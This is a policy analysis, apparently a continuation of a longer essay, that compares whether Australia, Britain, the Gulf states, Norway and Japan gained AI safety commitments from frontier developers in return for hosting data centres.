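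On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties that frontier developers would have. They would have to:

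- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish a safety and security framework
- keep up with standards as the technology changes

The list covers nearly everything a host worried about AI safety would ask for. In March, the Expectations included only some of the security items. But these are still plans, and the government hasn't set the size of the penalties or a date for introducing the bill.

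The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the duties would apply to AI companies operating in Australia, whether or not they have a data centre there. A developer serving Australian customers from Texas would have the same obligations as Anthropic in Queensland. This is much closer to the EU's approach than to a hosting bargain.

Hosting could still affect the outcome. A developer that wants approval for a campus has a reason not to fight the bill, and a regulator can collect a fine more easily from a company with assets in the country. But developers could also put pressure on the government, because it wants the new rules to attract investment. If they threaten to build elsewhere and ministers weaken the bill, the hope of hosting will have made Australia's safety rules worse. The copyright dispute shows that companies are willing to apply this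 kind of pressure.

The government is also consulting on standards for data centres. *Getting it right* (2026), a September paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C), separates requirements for every large data centre from further "Conditions for AI training". One heading there, "Australia’s security and safety will benefit from AI training", sounds more like an argument for hosting than a demand on developers. However, International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) describes frontier model safety as part of the consultation. If the final standards make training conditional on, say, access for the safety institute, Australia will be the clearest case of a host requiring safety measures in return for compute.

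### Britain's memoranda

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are legally non-binding and cover the use of AI in public services, investment in infrastructure, and work with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with the institute. As in Australia, neither memorandum makes commitments on one subject conditional on another.

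The order of events makes a trade unlikely. The institute was already testing companies' models in 2024, before either memorandum. OpenAI announced its British data-centre project, Stargate UK, only in September 2025, with plans for up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, a small site by Abu Dhabi's standards. OpenAI reportedly put the project on hold in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. Nothing public suggests that the institute lost access to OpenAI's models as a result.

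Anthropic is a similar case. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted in a March 2026 briefing that Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States and renting space in other companies' buildings elsewhere. Yet the company was giving British testers early access to its models. Britain's expertise and closeness to Washington explain this better than its land or electricity.

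Britain's other large projects depend mostly on Microsoft. In September 2025 the British company Nscale said it would build a site for Microsoft at Loughton, in Essex, with about 23,000 Nvidia chips due in early 2027. The two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal the same week. The deal, which wasn't binding, included cooperation between their AI institutes on testing and standards. Washington suspended it in December 2025 during a trade dispute, so safety terms in a wider deal can be suspended for reasons unrelated to safety.

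### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf agreements have many more conditions, and most of them fall on the hosts. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), G42 had to cut ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, accept deeper audits and use Microsoft's cloud platform. When Washington approved chips for a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE, it required Microsoft to keep out staff from embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations.

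Microsoft said that the agreement behind its investment was binding and covered responsible development and use of AI. So one of the few binding agreements in this field mentions something like AI safety, and its obligations fell largely on the host's own company.

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, of which Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

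That last promise is unusual because every gigawatt the UAE finances in the United States gives American companies somewhere other than the UAE to run their models. A government trying to build leverage would have resisted the promise, but Abu Dhabi probably cared more about getting the chips.

Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain through Humain, its national AI company. Nvidia announced it would supply 18,000 advanced chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. Humain said it wouldn't buy Huawei's equipment. The chips Washington approved for Humain in November 2025 came with the same kind of conditions as G42's.

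The public knows these agreements mainly through official summaries and news reports, which contain no promise by an American developer to test a model, report an incident or admit an inspector. Either government could have obtained such a promise privately, but officials on both sides publicized the investment and the chips, and a host that had gained influence over the safety of ChatGPT would have had good reason to publicize that too.

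### Norway and Malaysia

Norway's largest AI project began as a commercial venture. In July 2025 Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, a site near Narvik that would start at 230 megawatts and run on hydropower. They planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as the first customer. Norwegian start-ups and researchers were to have priority access to some of the computing power. Two months later Microsoft agreed to pay about $6.2 billion for capacity in Narvik. Neither announcement included any terms on model safety.

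The Norwegian government has a legal right that most hosts lack. Since 2025, data-centre operators have had to maintain adequate security and register with the communications regulator, which supervises them. This gives officials a way to enter the building and some knowledge of who runs it, but they would still learn little about how OpenAI or Microsoft tests a model.

Malaysia uses its authority over companies on its soil to help enforce American rules. In July 2025, largely because Washington was pressing it to stop chips reaching China, it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips.

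### The terms side by side

| Agreement | Host gave | Host got | Term on AI safety | Binding? | Who may inspect whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Anthropic, 2026 | A welcome for investment | Promises on energy and water, help for research | Exchanges with the safety institute | No | Neither side has a right |
| Britain and two developers, 2025 | Support for investment, a role in public services | Technical information, possible investment | Cooperation with the security institute | No | British testers, with the developer's consent |
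| UAE and Microsoft, 2024 | Ended ties with Huawei, accepted a board member | $1.5 billion and cloud services | Responsible use of AI | Yes, according to Microsoft | Audits of G42 |
| UAE and United States, 2025 | Tighter security rules, investment in American sites | Chips and a 5-gigawatt campus | None known | Chip licences are | United States checks the host |
| Saudi Arabia and United States, 2025 | Security and reporting promises | Chips | None known | Chip licences are | United States checks the host |
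| Norway and companies, 2025 | A site and hydropower | Priority computing for local users | None known | Commercial contracts | Norway checks the site's security |
| Japan and Anthropic, 2025 | No data centre involved | Joint work on testing methods | The main subject | No | Neither side has a right |

Each row is greatly simplified. The British row combines two memoranda. "None known" is a weaker finding for the Gulf states than for Norway because the Gulf agreements are more secret.

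### Who inspects whom

Washington has checked its Gulf hosts since before the 2025 agreements. In late 2024, the AI policy publication Transformer described a scheme the Commerce Department had just opened to approve foreign data centres in advance if they met its security standards. The scheme might also require on-site reviews, new reporting, and security commitments from the host government. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security stations an official in Dubai to check that American goods are with the buyers they were sold to.

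War on the Rocks proposes going much further, with Gulf operators keeping model weights in sealed hardware, logging every access and letting American auditors read the logs. Chips would report their location and what they were running, and a breach would automatically reduce the host's computing quota. With the same access to OpenAI's logs, the UAE would have most of what an AI safety inspector could want from a data centre. No host seems to have publicly asked for such access.

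For chips, the United States mostly inspects the host, rather than the other way round. Washington fears that China will get the chips, and it can refuse a licence until the host agrees to checks. A host rarely has a comparable chance to set conditions. By the time OpenAI's models arrive in Abu Dhabi, the UAE has already accepted the terms on which it got the chips.

The easing of chip rules in July 2026 reduced some of this oversight for approved companies in the UAE but gave Emirati inspectors no new rights.

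In Britain, the EU and Australia, inspection of AI models has not depended on hosting a data centre. British testers examine American models because the testers are good at it and the developers agree to it. The EU can legally require developers to hand over documents, and Australia plans to require independent evaluations by law. Norway can inspect a data centre, but its powers cover the building more than the models.

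In March, Australia and Anthropic were negotiating a confidentiality deed. A government that signs one may learn more from the developer but be able to tell its public less, which is another drawback for hosts. The deed could also be a hopeful sign, because a company doesn't usually ask for secrecy unless it expects to share something. The department withheld the deed's text.

### Memoranda without a data centre

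In October 2025 Anthropic opened an office in Tokyo and signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute to work together on ways of evaluating AI models. The memorandum didn't include a data centre. The year before, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the American AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release, also without any promise about where to build.

Anthropic said its work with Australia's institute would mirror its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. Australia was offering land and power for large data centres, yet it got roughly the same cooperation as Japan, which had not offered a site. This suggests that offering to host did not get Australia better safety terms.

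This comparison has some weaknesses. Japan is a much larger market than Australia and a close American ally, so Anthropic had other reasons to please it. Australia was also only a possible host when it signed, since Anthropic didn't take the Queensland lease until September. Under the hold-up argument, a host gains leverage after a company has spent money. A better test will come if Australia and Anthropic sign a detailed safety agreement once the campus is running. If Japan then gets the same terms, hosting probably contributed little.

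Hosts may also be able to get standard cooperation without using leverage. Anthropic wants governments to trust it, and it learns something from their testers. If a developer will sign a memorandum with any friendly country that has a safety institute, a host should use its leverage to get things that developers otherwise refuse, such as a binding right to reports on every serious incident.

### Never asked, or asked and refused

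Hosts may have won so little because they never tried to trade compute for safety. The Australian record mostly supports this. Officials listed what they wanted from Anthropic, and the part of the list they released includes no safety terms. In the Expectations, Australia could choose what to ask for in return for fast approval, and it chose terms on power and water. The UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted chips, while Norwegian companies wanted customers for their electricity.

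Hosts have sensible reasons not to ask for safety terms. A government competing with other hosts doesn't want to seem difficult, and there was little public demand for such terms until the accidents of mid-2026. Australia's government had asked for almost nothing in March but was planning six binding duties by November. Its view of the danger had changed by then, though its bargaining position on data centres was much the same.

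The other possibility is that hosts asked and developers refused. The weak safety clause in the Australian memorandum would fit this, since negotiators often settle on vague wording when one side objects to precise terms. The agenda item on crisis reporting shows that officials had the subject in mind. Anthropic also promised more in its announcement than in the signed text, which could mean that it was willing to cooperate but not to sign a commitment to do so. It could equally mean that the Australians didn't think to ask.

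The blacked-out passages are consistent with either account. The department withheld the list of sensitivities in the ministers' briefing because releasing it could damage international relations. The list might concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was under way at the time, or a request that Washington would have disliked.

The first reading is more likely, at perhaps three to one for Australia. Confidence is lower for the Gulf, where so little is public. A failed request usually leaves a trace, such as a minister's complaint or a leak from the other side. Amodei's request on copyright reached the newspapers within three months.

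A few documents could settle the Australian case. One is the February draft of the memorandum, which was attached to an email of 18 March. If the safety clause in that draft gave the institute a right to test models and the April text doesn't, Australia asked for that right and didn't get it. If the wording is the same, the clause was probably vague from the start. The confidentiality deed would show what kind of information Anthropic expected to hand over. Any conditions the treasurer attaches to the Queensland lease would show whether Australia asked again when it had a definite site to offer.

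For the Gulf, the most useful documents are the full May 2025 agreements, the chip licences and any drafts that the UAE proposed. OpenAI's contract with G42 might also contain rights that neither company has mentioned. In Britain, the institute's testing agreements would show whether any developer made access to its models conditional on planning permission or electricity, though the dates make that doubtful.

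The February draft may be the easiest of these to get. Australian officials also withheld "Engagement Architecture", a two-page paper that presumably set out how the government meant to deal with Anthropic under the memorandum. They withheld it because it was part of their internal deliberations, a reason that is valid under Australian law only while release would be against the public interest.
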